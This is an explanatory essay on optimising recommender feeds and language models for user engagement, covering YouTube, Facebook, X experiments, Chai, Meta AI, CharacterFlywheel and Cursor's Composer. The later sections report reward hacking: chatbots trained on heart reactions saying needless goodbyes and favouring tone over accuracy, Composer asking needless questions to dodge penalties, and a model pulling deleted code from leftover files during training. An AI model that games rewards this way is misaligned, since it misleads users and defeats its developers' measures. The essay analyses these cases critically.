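Exploration reduces engagement at first. Suppose a user sees 100 posts a day and clicks on 10% of them. If the feed replaces five of those posts with random ones that have a click rate of 2%, clicks fall by 4%, from 10 a day to 9.6. A short A/B test will record that loss but, as with Amazon's new products, may miss much of the benefit. Random posts may also include abusive or fraudulent ones, so a company should explore only among posts that have passed its basic checks.

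### YouTube's move from clicks to surveys

At first, YouTube recommended the videos people were most likely to click on. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering, explains in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) that this was not enough, because someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on a promising title and find a person in a bedroom talking about the match.

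In 2012 YouTube began favouring watch time, the number of minutes people spend on a video. Goodrow says views immediately fell by 20%, but the company kept the change because it thought viewers were getting more value. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how a later version worked. During training, each video that someone clicked counted in proportion to how long they watched it, so the model learned to predict expected watch time rather than the chance of a click.

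In 2012, YouTube also set a company-wide target of a billion hours of watch time a day, which it reached in 2016. But people can watch for a long time and regret it. Goodrow gives the example of staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

YouTube therefore began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts the time spent on a video as "valued watch time" only if the viewer gives it four or five. Few people answer, so the company trained a model to predict everyone else's ratings. YouTube checks the predictions against survey answers kept out of the training data.

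These invented figures for three videos show how much the choice matters. YouTube has shown each video 1,000 times.

| | Misleading match highlights | Sensational compilation | Cookery lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | **100** | 50 | 40 |
| Minutes watched per click | 0.5 | 8 | 6 |
| Total minutes | 50 | **400** | 240 |
| Share of minutes rated four or five stars | 10% | 30% | 80% |
| Valued minutes | 5 | 120 | **192** |

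Each measure puts a different video first. Surveys bring the ranking closer to what viewers say they want, but viewers who answer may differ from those who don't. A viewer can also give five stars to a video full of false medical advice. Separately, in 2019 YouTube began reducing recommendations of what it calls borderline content and harmful misinformation. It later reported a 70% drop in the time Americans spent watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they did not subscribe to.

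Critics argued that YouTube's recommendations led people step by step to extreme videos. Later studies cited by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. These findings weaken the claim that the recommendations were the main cause, but they don't show how optimising for watch time affected the site in the first years after YouTube adopted that target.

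### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell during 2017, and users were writing fewer original posts. In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would put more emphasis on interactions between friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. Facebook built a new measure for this, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), in just over a month.

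Two news reports describe the change from internal documents. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) wrote *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* for the Wall Street Journal, and Metz wrote *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* for CNN. Metz gives these weights for the first half of 2018:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
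| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give different figures for event invitations, with 5 points for a reply and 30 for a significant one. A comment generally counted as significant if it had at least five different words or word fragments. Facebook also multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment between strangers therefore earned 9 points (30 × 0.3). The published formula did not distinguish friendly comments from insults.

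To choose the weights, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. The company also ran experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write. The weights therefore partly reflected what made people post more, which isn't the same as what they found meaningful.

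The change worked by several of Facebook's own measures. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly rose. Hagey and Horwitz report that people spent less time on Facebook, but according to a 2019 company note that Metz described, they spent more time looking at their News Feeds. In Facebook's surveys from the summer of 2018, many users felt that their feeds had got worse.

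Staff soon found evidence of side effects. In November 2018, a researcher at the company analysed links to BuzzFeed and found that posts with more negative comments also got more clicks. The researcher saw the same pattern at 13 other publishers. BuzzFeed's chief executive had complained that divisive material did best under the new formula. Other researchers reported that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

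Facebook's researchers also heard complaints from political parties in Europe, Taiwan and India. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of negative posts in its output from 50% to 80%. The complaints fit the company's own data, but they should be treated with some caution, because BuzzFeed had lost traffic and a party that runs a negative campaign has a reason to blame Facebook.

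Facebook altered the formula several times:

- By the end of September 2018, it was combining MSI with more recommended video in 11 countries. Staff had found in April that reliance on MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India.
- In spring 2020, it reduced the effect of "downstream MSI" on civic and health posts. This part of the score favoured posts likely to collect comments and shares as people passed them on. Early tests had shown that reducing it helped limit false content.
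- It cut the "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and then planned to reduce it to zero around October 2020.

Nieman Lab (2021) reported that after Facebook removed the angry reaction's weight, users saw less misinformation and were just as active. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* says that Facebook had given the extra weight to all five new reactions, including "love", and disputes the suggestion in some coverage that it had singled out anger.

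The company was less willing to make changes that could reduce MSI. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed applying the downstream change more widely. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook could therefore reject a change intended to protect users because it lowered a measure meant to represent their well-being. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

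A Facebook spokesman denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and said that some partisan ones had been growing for decades before social media. The company also said it had tested several versions of the change before launch and kept refining the formula. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw ranking, acknowledged that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and said that a separate team worked to limit the harm. These replies address the claim that Facebook caused political division, but not the narrower claim that its formula gave publishers a reason to be more divisive.

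### What independent researchers found on X

Outside researchers can't see most companies' internal tests, but they can compare a ranked feed with one in chronological order. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues made this comparison for 806 Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each user's ranked timeline, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

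The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations of the chronological ratings.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
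| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Both timelines reflect the accounts each user chose to follow, so those choices alone can't explain the extra anger. Users also didn't say they wanted it. They slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones.

Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person had asked to see. The reordered feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked timeline. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed based on stated preferences could therefore show people fewer opposing views, which is one reason some researchers prefer to rank for agreement across groups. The small pool of tweets limits this result, since a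 real platform could search more widely for polite posts from the other side.

Replies may explain part of the gap between what people want and what the ranking promotes. Epstein and colleagues studied 715 American users of X in autumn 2024, comparing each person's values with those expressed in posts. People's values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the ranking promoted. People mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched less well, and Democrats' replies tended slightly towards posts that conflicted with their values.

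A person who writes "this is disgraceful" under a post produces the same kind of signal as one who thanks the author. If the system then shows the critic more posts like it, they may reply again. Epstein and colleagues propose this loop as an explanation but did not test it directly, and their data on individual behaviour covered only 961 actions by 149 people.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

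An audit shows what the ranking promotes, but measuring its effect on people requires an experiment. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to replace the usual ranked feed with a chronological one for some Facebook and Instagram users for three months. The study included more than 20,000 users on each platform. The result also matters to regulators, because EU law now requires very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling.

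The chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms. As *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* reports, it also showed them more political and untrustworthy content, while reducing uncivil content on Facebook. Yet it did not significantly change how polarised people were or what they knew about politics. Two related experiments reduced reshared posts and posts from like-minded sources, and also found no effect on political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

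Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) made a narrower change to the feed in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in revised form in 2025. They recruited 1,256 people who used X during the 2024 US election campaign and reordered their feeds with a browser extension, without X's help. A language model identified political posts that showed at least four of eight features, such as hostility towards the other party or support for political violence. These posts made up about 11% of the feed.

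After a three-day baseline, the extension spent a week moving such posts down for one group and adding more of them for another. Each group had its own control group. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

- The group that saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 points higher than its control group did. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 4.06.
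- The group that saw more of them rated it 2.5 points lower, with an interval from −4.79 to −0.17.

Piccardi and colleagues estimate that Americans' feelings towards the other party took about three years to cool by as much. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller, but chance is a less likely explanation because two separate groups moved in opposite directions. People also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed with fewer hostile posts, but these effects were not detectable in the survey afterwards.

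Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reshares, and argue that any effect on engagement would be small. But their experiment can't rule out a larger effect on some measures. For example, the reshare rate in the group shown more hostile posts was 1.07%, about twice the 0.52% in its control group, yet the difference was not significant.

They also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, which complicates the usual explanation that people respond most to hostility. But political posts got more engagement than other posts, and a third of the political posts in these feeds were hostile, so a ranker that promotes politics in general would also promote hostility. A high weight on replies could add to this effect even if hostile and moderate posts get the same total number of reactions.

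The latest large experiment suggests that the effects of a ranked feed depend on whether people are starting or stopping use of it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. At the start, 76% were using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one.

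People who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed became more engaged, and their views on current issues became more conservative. For example, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. An index of views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. People who switched from the ranked to the chronological feed showed no comparable change in the other direction.

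Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the accounts people followed. X's ranking promoted conservative posts and political activists, and people who tried it followed more conservative activists and kept following them after it was turned off. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

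This explanation is plausible but not certain. The people who had chosen a chronological feed before the experiment were older and more educated on average. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but the groups may have differed in ways they could not measure. The effects appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. They may be specific to X in 2023, because a feed that promoted other content could move opinions in another direction or not at all.

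### Why attitudes may not change with the feed

Engagement ranking can promote hostile posts even if attitudes change little over a three-month experiment. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt immediately after each tweet, while Guess and colleagues measured general attitudes at the end of a long campaign. A post may make someone dislike their opponents for a few minutes without changing an opinion they have held for years. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on partisanship or feelings towards the parties, even though views on particular issues changed.

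Switching to a chronological feed also doesn't isolate the effect of hostility. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil content but increased untrustworthy content, and the effects of these changes could have offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues kept the rest of the feed largely the same, which may be why they found an effect. Facebook's standard feed may also have been less harmful than normal during the 2020 experiment, because Facebook had introduced emergency changes to its ranking around the election, as Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 letter to *Science*.

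If ranked feeds change whom people follow, as they did on X, switching to a chronological feed for three months would remove only part of the ranked feeds' influence. Most people in the Meta experiment had probably used ranked feeds for years, so both groups had already been exposed to the effect the researchers hoped to measure.

The experiments also can't detect harm that reaches both groups equally. If a Polish party makes its posts more negative to suit Facebook's ranking, people with a chronological feed see those posts too, so comparing the two groups would miss the change, however many users took part. To measure it, researchers would have to alter the ranking for whole countries or communities and compare what publishers write, which few platforms would allow.

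## Training language models on users' reactions

A feed can promote an angry post only after someone has written it, but a language model writes its own text. Training a model on users' reactions may therefore teach it any wording that tends to get those reactions, even if nobody proposed it. Meta and Cursor have both described such training in enough detail to show what went wrong. Chai Research, a smaller company, had already tried a milder version.

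### Chai's trial of 2023

Chai runs an app in which people talk to characters such as invented friends and mentors. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tried to make its chatbot more engaging by taking labels from users' ordinary behaviour instead of paying people to rate replies. A reply counted as good if the user kept talking afterwards or did not press the button that asks for a new version.

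A small reward model learned to predict these labels. Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app showed the one with the highest score. The chatbot itself stayed the same. Over thirty days, Chai compared three reward models with a chatbot that had none, using separate groups of new users:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Retention on day 30 |
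|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least, so a team choosing by conversation length would have picked the worst of the three on the measure the company cared about most. The retention figures each have a margin of about 4.5 percentage points, so the gap between the top two rows is only about twice its combined uncertainty. The preprint also has placeholders where a few numbers should be, which is a reason not to rely on its finer details.

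Chai also asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which could easily be chance. Low ratings were more informative because they were rarer, and a reward model trained to avoid replies with one or two stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%.

Choosing from 16 drafts instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but it would have cost about four times as much to run, and each extra second of waiting shortened conversations by about 3%. Chai kept to four drafts. These measures all count app use, so the trial can't show whether the people who stayed were better off. Irvine and colleagues planned to train the chatbot itself next.

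### Meta's choice of the heart

Meta trained Meta AI, its general-purpose chatbot, on users' reactions. Companies usually train such models on the judgements of paid annotators, who follow written guidelines. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators may not share ordinary users' priorities. They looked for a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction.

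Han and colleagues chose the heart, which a user adds by pressing and holding a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one, but a service of Meta's size still collects many. They also compared the signals with retention, which they defined as being active between 8 and 14 days after the first day of use. If a user's share of first-day replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. For the same difference in share, the odds were 5% higher for thumbs-up and 7% lower for thumbs-down.

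These are correlations across users, so they don't show that earning more hearts would make anyone stay. In the later experiment, the most successful version raised the share of replies that received a heart from 0.1% to 0.128%. Even if hearts did cause retention at the rate above, that increase of 0.028 percentage points would raise the odds of retention by only about 0.02%.

To train the reward model, Meta collected one million replies, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. About 100,000 of the replies had received a heart. The team deliberately included more of these because a random sample of one million would have contained only about 1,000. When Han and colleagues tested the model on later conversations, it scored a reply with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time.

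The reward model mostly detected tone. Han and colleagues found that it was poor at telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely react with a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Removing such examples from the training data made little difference.

They also checked whether the reward model could predict live results. They had ten earlier versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the scores for each version. The averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions that A/B tests had measured. With ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so the correlation is strong even at the lower end.

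This makes the reward model useful for forecasting hearts, and Han and colleagues suggest using it to block releases that would reduce them, alongside checks on accuracy, helpfulness and safety. But Meta had not trained any of those ten versions to earn hearts. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of what happens once a model starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### Three versions of Meta AI

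Meta next trained three versions of the same 70-billion-parameter model. Separate reward models scored each reply for helpfulness, safety and the chance that a user would react with a heart. The model wrote four replies to each prompt, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for changing too much from the original model. All three versions gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and differed only in the weight on hearts.

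| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Heart reactions in the A/B test | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 (−4%) | 1.28 (−16%) |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests in offline tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The percentages for helpfulness are hard to interpret, because the zero on such a scale is arbitrary. Meta trained the helpfulness model on pairs of replies, and in the standard formula only the difference between two scores matters:

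chance that an annotator prefers reply A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If Meta reports the scores on their original scale, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer a typical baseline reply to one from the aggressive version about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%. This is a smaller loss than a reader might expect from the 16% figure, and it is only a prediction by another reward model, which may have its own errors.

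### Why the model learned to say goodbye

Many people leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart. The reward model therefore gave goodbyes high scores, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye more often.

In the original conversations, when the chatbot said goodbye and received a heart, it was usually because the user was satisfied and ready to leave. Saying goodbye to someone who isn't ready to leave copies the wording without the satisfaction behind it. In one example from Han and colleagues, a user greeted the chatbot partway through a conversation, and a high-scoring reply said it had been nice chatting. When another user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn.

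The goodbyes, though easy to spot, can explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. If a goodbye doubled a reply's chance of a heart, raising the share of goodbyes from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the rest probably came from tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

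It is harder to judge whether the new tone is an improvement. In one comparison, a user says the day is going badly. The baseline reply offers support and asks what is on the user's mind. The reply with the higher heart score adds that tough times are temporary, offers a list of resources and drops the final question. Some people would prefer the second reply, and others would want the chatbot to ask what is on their mind.

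The training method probably made the goodbyes more likely. Each reward model scored replies to its own set of prompts, so no helpfulness score directly counted against a needless goodbye on the prompts used for hearts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a reply for its chance of getting a heart only when it also scores well for helpfulness. A goodbye would then earn credit only when the user expects the conversation to end. They had not yet tested this.

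The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. In the training data, hearts were also most common in emotional conversations like these, so the signal came disproportionately from people who used Meta AI for company. But the resulting model answered all users, including those with practical questions about things like tax forms.

### Whether the increase in hearts was real

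Meta randomly assigned users to versions, but Han and colleagues calculated significance as if each prompt had come from a different person. With one million prompts per version, the baseline would have received 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. Treating the prompts as independent gives p-values of 0.034 for the moderate version and about 0.000000004 for the aggressive one.

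Hearts are unlikely to be independent, because some people give them often and most never do. Five users who each gave 20 hearts could account for the moderate version's 97 extra hearts. The correction depends on how many prompts each user sends and how similar that user's reactions are to each other, as with the thumbs-down ratings in the fern example.

Suppose every user sends ten prompts, and one user in 100 gives a heart to 10% of replies while the others never give one. This matches the observed average of 0.1%. The correlation between two reactions from the same user is then about 0.1, and the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.1 ≈ 1.9 times the variance used in the original calculation.

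| | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in hearts | 9.7% | 28% |
| 95% interval, treating prompts as independent | 0.7% to 18.7% | 18.7% to 37.4% |
| 95% interval in the example | −3% to 22% | 15% to 41% |

The moderate result would no longer be significant, and would lose significance even if the variance were only 17% larger than Meta assumed. The aggressive result would remain significant unless the variance were about nine times as large, which is unlikely without a few extremely active users. Han and colleagues say that each version received at least a million prompts, so the true margins may be somewhat narrower.

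The evidence is strong that heavy training on hearts produced more of them. It is much weaker for the moderate version, which the researchers thought balanced hearts and helpfulness better and which a company would be more likely to launch. Meta could settle the question by calculating how often each user gave hearts and comparing the averages.

Another problem, which a larger sample would not fix, is that the test counted hearts per reply. Suppose someone sends ten messages and gives one heart at the end. If the chatbot ends the conversation after eight messages and the user still gives one heart, the rate rises from 10% to 12.5%. Versions that say goodbye more and ask fewer questions could plausibly shorten conversations and raise the rate like this. Counting hearts per user would show whether they did.

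Li shows that changing a model can also change what people ask. If a warmer chatbot attracts more requests for companionship, the overall rate of heart reactions can rise even if no reply gets better. This can't fully explain the increase here, because hearts also rose within individual kinds of use. Meta could separate the effects by reporting how often each kind of request occurred.

The heart was chosen partly because it correlated with retention, but the published results of the A/B test don't include retention. Han and colleagues warn that the goodbyes may please users now but reduce their long-term engagement.

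### Giving reactions a smaller role

Another team at Meta relied much less on reactions. It built the models behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the models and say that the aim was to increase engagement.

Nie and colleagues tried five signals: whether the user wrote again within ten minutes, hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written feedback. They kept only continued conversation and thumbs-up, which they used to help select training examples. The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. Live signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering, and they say that how to use these signals effectively in reinforcement learning is an open research question.

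Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The exception, version 12, shows that annotators' judgements don't prevent reward hacking. The team had two reward models. One, trained on conversations with the public, rated version 12's replies higher than those of the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50% to 65%. The other, trained on conversations with the team's own testers, did so in only 43.7%.

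Among people who used the characters, use fell by 2.9%. The share of replies with emojis also rose sharply. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had fitted the model to one reward model's scores instead of users' preferences. They now treat a large gap between the two reward models as a warning, and aim for a win rate of about 60%, with an upper limit of 65%. The next three versions stayed within that limit and engagement rose again. This supports the rule, though three versions is a small sample.

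Their A/B tests avoided the mistake in the heart study by first calculating a figure for each user. "Breadth" is the average share of days, or other set periods, when a user was active. "Depth" is the average amount of use among people who used the characters at all.

Depth can mislead when reported alone. Suppose half of the users send 2 messages a week and the other half send 20, for an average of 11. If all the light users leave, depth rises to 20 but breadth falls, so the team was right to report both.

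Training for engagement also weakened the model's mathematics and programming. The last version before launch scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the general-purpose Llama model on which Meta had built it. On a set of programming problems, the score fell from 86.0% to 66.6%. People who want to talk to fictional characters may not mind, but a company that trained its general assistant in the same way would need to watch for such losses. The characters did, however, follow their creators' instructions better, with violations falling from 26.6% of replies in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth.

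*PushGen* (2025) describes another system, a model that writes notifications to promote videos. People click more when a notification names a celebrity or gives a specific number. Training the model to earn clicks can make it add such details more often, until it mentions things that aren't in the video. The team therefore used its reward model only to choose between drafts, and postponed reinforcement learning until it could add checks on the content.

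### Why Cursor trains on fresh data

Cursor, by contrast, trains its coding model, Composer, on live user reactions in the five-hour rounds described earlier. Jackson and colleagues say this speed matters because users are then reacting to the model Cursor is training, or to one almost identical to it. Engineers call such data on-policy.

Training a model on feedback about an older version can overcorrect a fault. Suppose a model adds many unnecessary comments to its code, and users delete them. Training on those reactions reduces the comments to about the right level. If the next update still used reactions to the old version, it would reduce the comments further and leave users with too little explanation. Reactions to the new version would show that the problem had been fixed.

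Meta's work on AI characters offers some independent evidence. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of a model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on the newer prompts scored 10.6% higher on depth and 1.6% higher on breadth.

Reward models go out of date too. One that Meta trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 matched their choices 72.5% of the time on data from that month, but only 56% to 58% of the time on batches from the following three months. Guessing would give 50%. Retraining with the later batches raised the model's accuracy on them to above 70%.

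Training on live requests makes it harder to judge how well the model did. In a simulation, engineers can have the model attempt the same task 16 or even 128 times and reward the better attempts, but a real user normally sees only one. If that user is unhappy, engineers can't tell from the single result whether the model did badly or the task was unusually hard. Cursor therefore needs very large batches for differences in task difficulty to average out.

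Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that training on users' reactions is inefficient because many of Cursor's processors sit idle between steps. The method also can't create a good model from scratch, since nobody would use a bad one long enough to provide feedback. Cursor first teaches the model to reason and use tools in simulations, where a strange answer wastes some computing time but doesn't disrupt anyone's work.

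Cassano says the live training looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" with an output, but he would not discuss the company's reward signal in detail. Outsiders therefore can't check which behaviours count for or against the model.

### What Cursor's A/B results show

Besides the small rise in edits kept and the small fall in dissatisfied messages, Cursor reported that responses arrived 10.3% faster. Speed might explain some of the fall in dissatisfied messages, since people can get impatient with a slow assistant even if its code is good. Chai's users ended conversations sooner when replies took longer.

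The share of edits that stay in the code has the same weakness as GitHub's acceptance rate, because a model can raise it by attempting only safe edits. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many edits each version made. They also give no sample sizes or confidence intervals, so readers can't tell how precisely they measured gains of 2% or 3%.

The gains may still be real despite these gaps. Cursor compared the versions on live users, and the measures moved in the desired directions. But the numbers of edits and completed tasks would help show whether Composer had become more useful or merely more cautious.

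### Two ways to avoid a bad score

At one point, Composer learned to be too cautious. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and asking a clarifying question instead gave users no edit to reject. It began to put off risky edits by asking questions, even when it didn't need the answers.

An invented reward shows how this can happen. Suppose an edit earns 1 point if the user keeps it and loses 3 if the user rejects it. With a 70% chance that the user will keep it, the expected reward is:

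0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2

A question earns 0, so training favours asking, even though most users would have been happy with the edit. The model would learn to ask whenever an edit had less than a 75% chance of success.

The invalid tool commands mentioned earlier worked in almost the same way, because Cursor at first left them out of training. In both cases the model could avoid a probable penalty by doing something that was neither rewarded nor penalised.

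Cursor now counts the invalid commands as failures, but Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they first noticed them. They found the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer made edits. That rate had begun to fall steeply, and they changed the reward until the rate stabilised.

A rule for questions is harder to get right because some questions are useful. If the model in the example lost half a point for each question, it would attempt any edit with more than a 62.5% chance of success. If it lost 4 points, it would never ask, even when a request could mean two completely different things. Jackson and colleagues don't publish the rule they adopted.

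### Whether real users expose cheating

Cursor accepts that training on live use gives a model more opportunities to exploit mistakes in the scoring, but Jackson and colleagues argue that these exploits are harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. In live use, people who need working code will object when they don't get it, which alerts developers to each exploit.

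Users' reactions can expose some cheating that simulated tests miss. A model may pass a simulated test by producing code that works only for that test. A programmer who runs the code on a real project will soon find that it fails, then delete it or complain. If the company records either response, the cheating lowers the model's score.

The argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, and both of Composer's hacks exploited cases where it didn't. A user who received a needless question may well have been annoyed, but the question involved no edit, so the part of the reward based on edits didn't penalise it. Users' dissatisfaction alone did not stop the model from learning the behaviour, and engineers discovered the problem from a chart of editing rates.

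Developers can sometimes detect cheating in a simulation. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the company deleted a feature from a program and asked the model to rebuild it. In one case, the model extracted part of the deleted code from a leftover file. In another, it decompiled an outside software library to work out how it functioned. Cursor discovered both cases with AI tools that monitored the training. A company can also use such tools on live training, whether or not any user complains.

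Users expose a fault only if they notice it and react in time, in a way that the company counts. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A security flaw may go unnoticed for months, and the edit containing it will meanwhile count as a success. The same is true of code that works today but will be hard to maintain. People also keep mediocre edits because rewriting them would take longer than putting up with them.

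The table applies these conditions to faults in a coding assistant and a chatbot.

| Fault | Can the user tell? | Likely effect on the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Code that doesn't run | Usually within minutes | The user deletes it or complains |
| A needless question about code | Yes | None on a measure of edits, unless the user complains |
| A security flaw | Rarely | The edit stays and counts as a success |
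| A premature goodbye | Yes | No heart, as with 99.9% of replies |
| A false medical claim in a kind reply | Often not | It may earn a heart |
| Praise for a bad plan | Often not | It may earn a heart or a thumbs-up |

A programmer can run Composer's code and see whether it works, so Cursor's signals reflect correctness in a way that heart reactions do not. Someone who asks Meta AI about a medicine can tell immediately whether the reply is kind, but may never find out whether it is true. Training on hearts therefore improves tone far more reliably than accuracy, and the reward model's difficulty with facts is unsurprising.

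The heart also records only approval. Meta's reward model treated every reply without a heart as a negative example, so it didn't distinguish a user who was furious about a false answer from one who was satisfied but didn't react. Cursor does count dissatisfied messages. Adding thumbs-down ratings would help a chatbot company reduce faults that users notice, but not flattery that they enjoy. OpenAI used both thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew.

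Users may also manipulate a model deliberately, and Han and colleagues note that some user feedback is adversarial. For example, a group of accounts that always kept suggestions using a particular software package might teach a coding model to recommend it. Ordinary users would have no reason to object unless the package caused problems they could see.

### Using behaviour only for what users can judge

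A company can limit these problems by training on users' behaviour only where it is good evidence. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the coding company Cognition that looks for bugs in recent changes to a program. Users can tell when the tool takes too long, but may not know when it has missed a bug.

The team therefore scored the tool's accuracy against bugs that programmers had later fixed, and used users' behaviour only to decide how fast the tool should be. The team recorded how long colleagues testing an early version waited before switching to something else. The penalty for a slow answer depended on the share of people who would already have left. For example, if 30% had switched away by 20 seconds, a 20-second answer would receive a penalty of about 0.3.

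Feng and colleagues first trained the model on accuracy alone and added the penalty later. When they included both from the start, the model tended to give fast, shallow answers that missed real bugs. In the second stage, the model at first became faster with almost no loss of accuracy, but further gains in speed reduced accuracy more and more. The team could see both speed and accuracy, and chose where to stop. A company that trains on a single reaction has no separate measure of accuracy, so it can't see when the losses begin to grow.

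## Finding the users whom the average hides

A company that measures well-being directly can still miss serious harm if it looks only at the average. Suppose the owner of the fern chatbot asks users to rate how their lives are going from 0 to 100. A new version raises the score of 98% of users by 1 point and lowers the score of the other 2% by 20 points. The average change is:

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = +0.58

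The company would record an improvement, although 200,000 of its 10 million users would be much worse off. The average falls only when the harmed users lose more in total than everyone else gains. If 2% of users are harmed, their average loss has to be more than 49 times the average gain among the others.

| Share of users harmed | Loss per harmed user | Average change if everyone else gains 1 point |
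|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | +0.39 |
| 2% | 20 | +0.58 |
| 2% | 49 | 0 |
| 2% | 60 | −0.22 |
| 5% | 20 | −0.05 |

Even a fall of 0.22 points would be hard to detect. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15, the sample-size rule from the section on A/B tests gives 16 × 225 / 0.22², or about 74,000 survey answers in each group. If the company knew which users were at risk and compared only them, it could detect a 20-point loss with about nine people in each group (16 × 225 / 20²).

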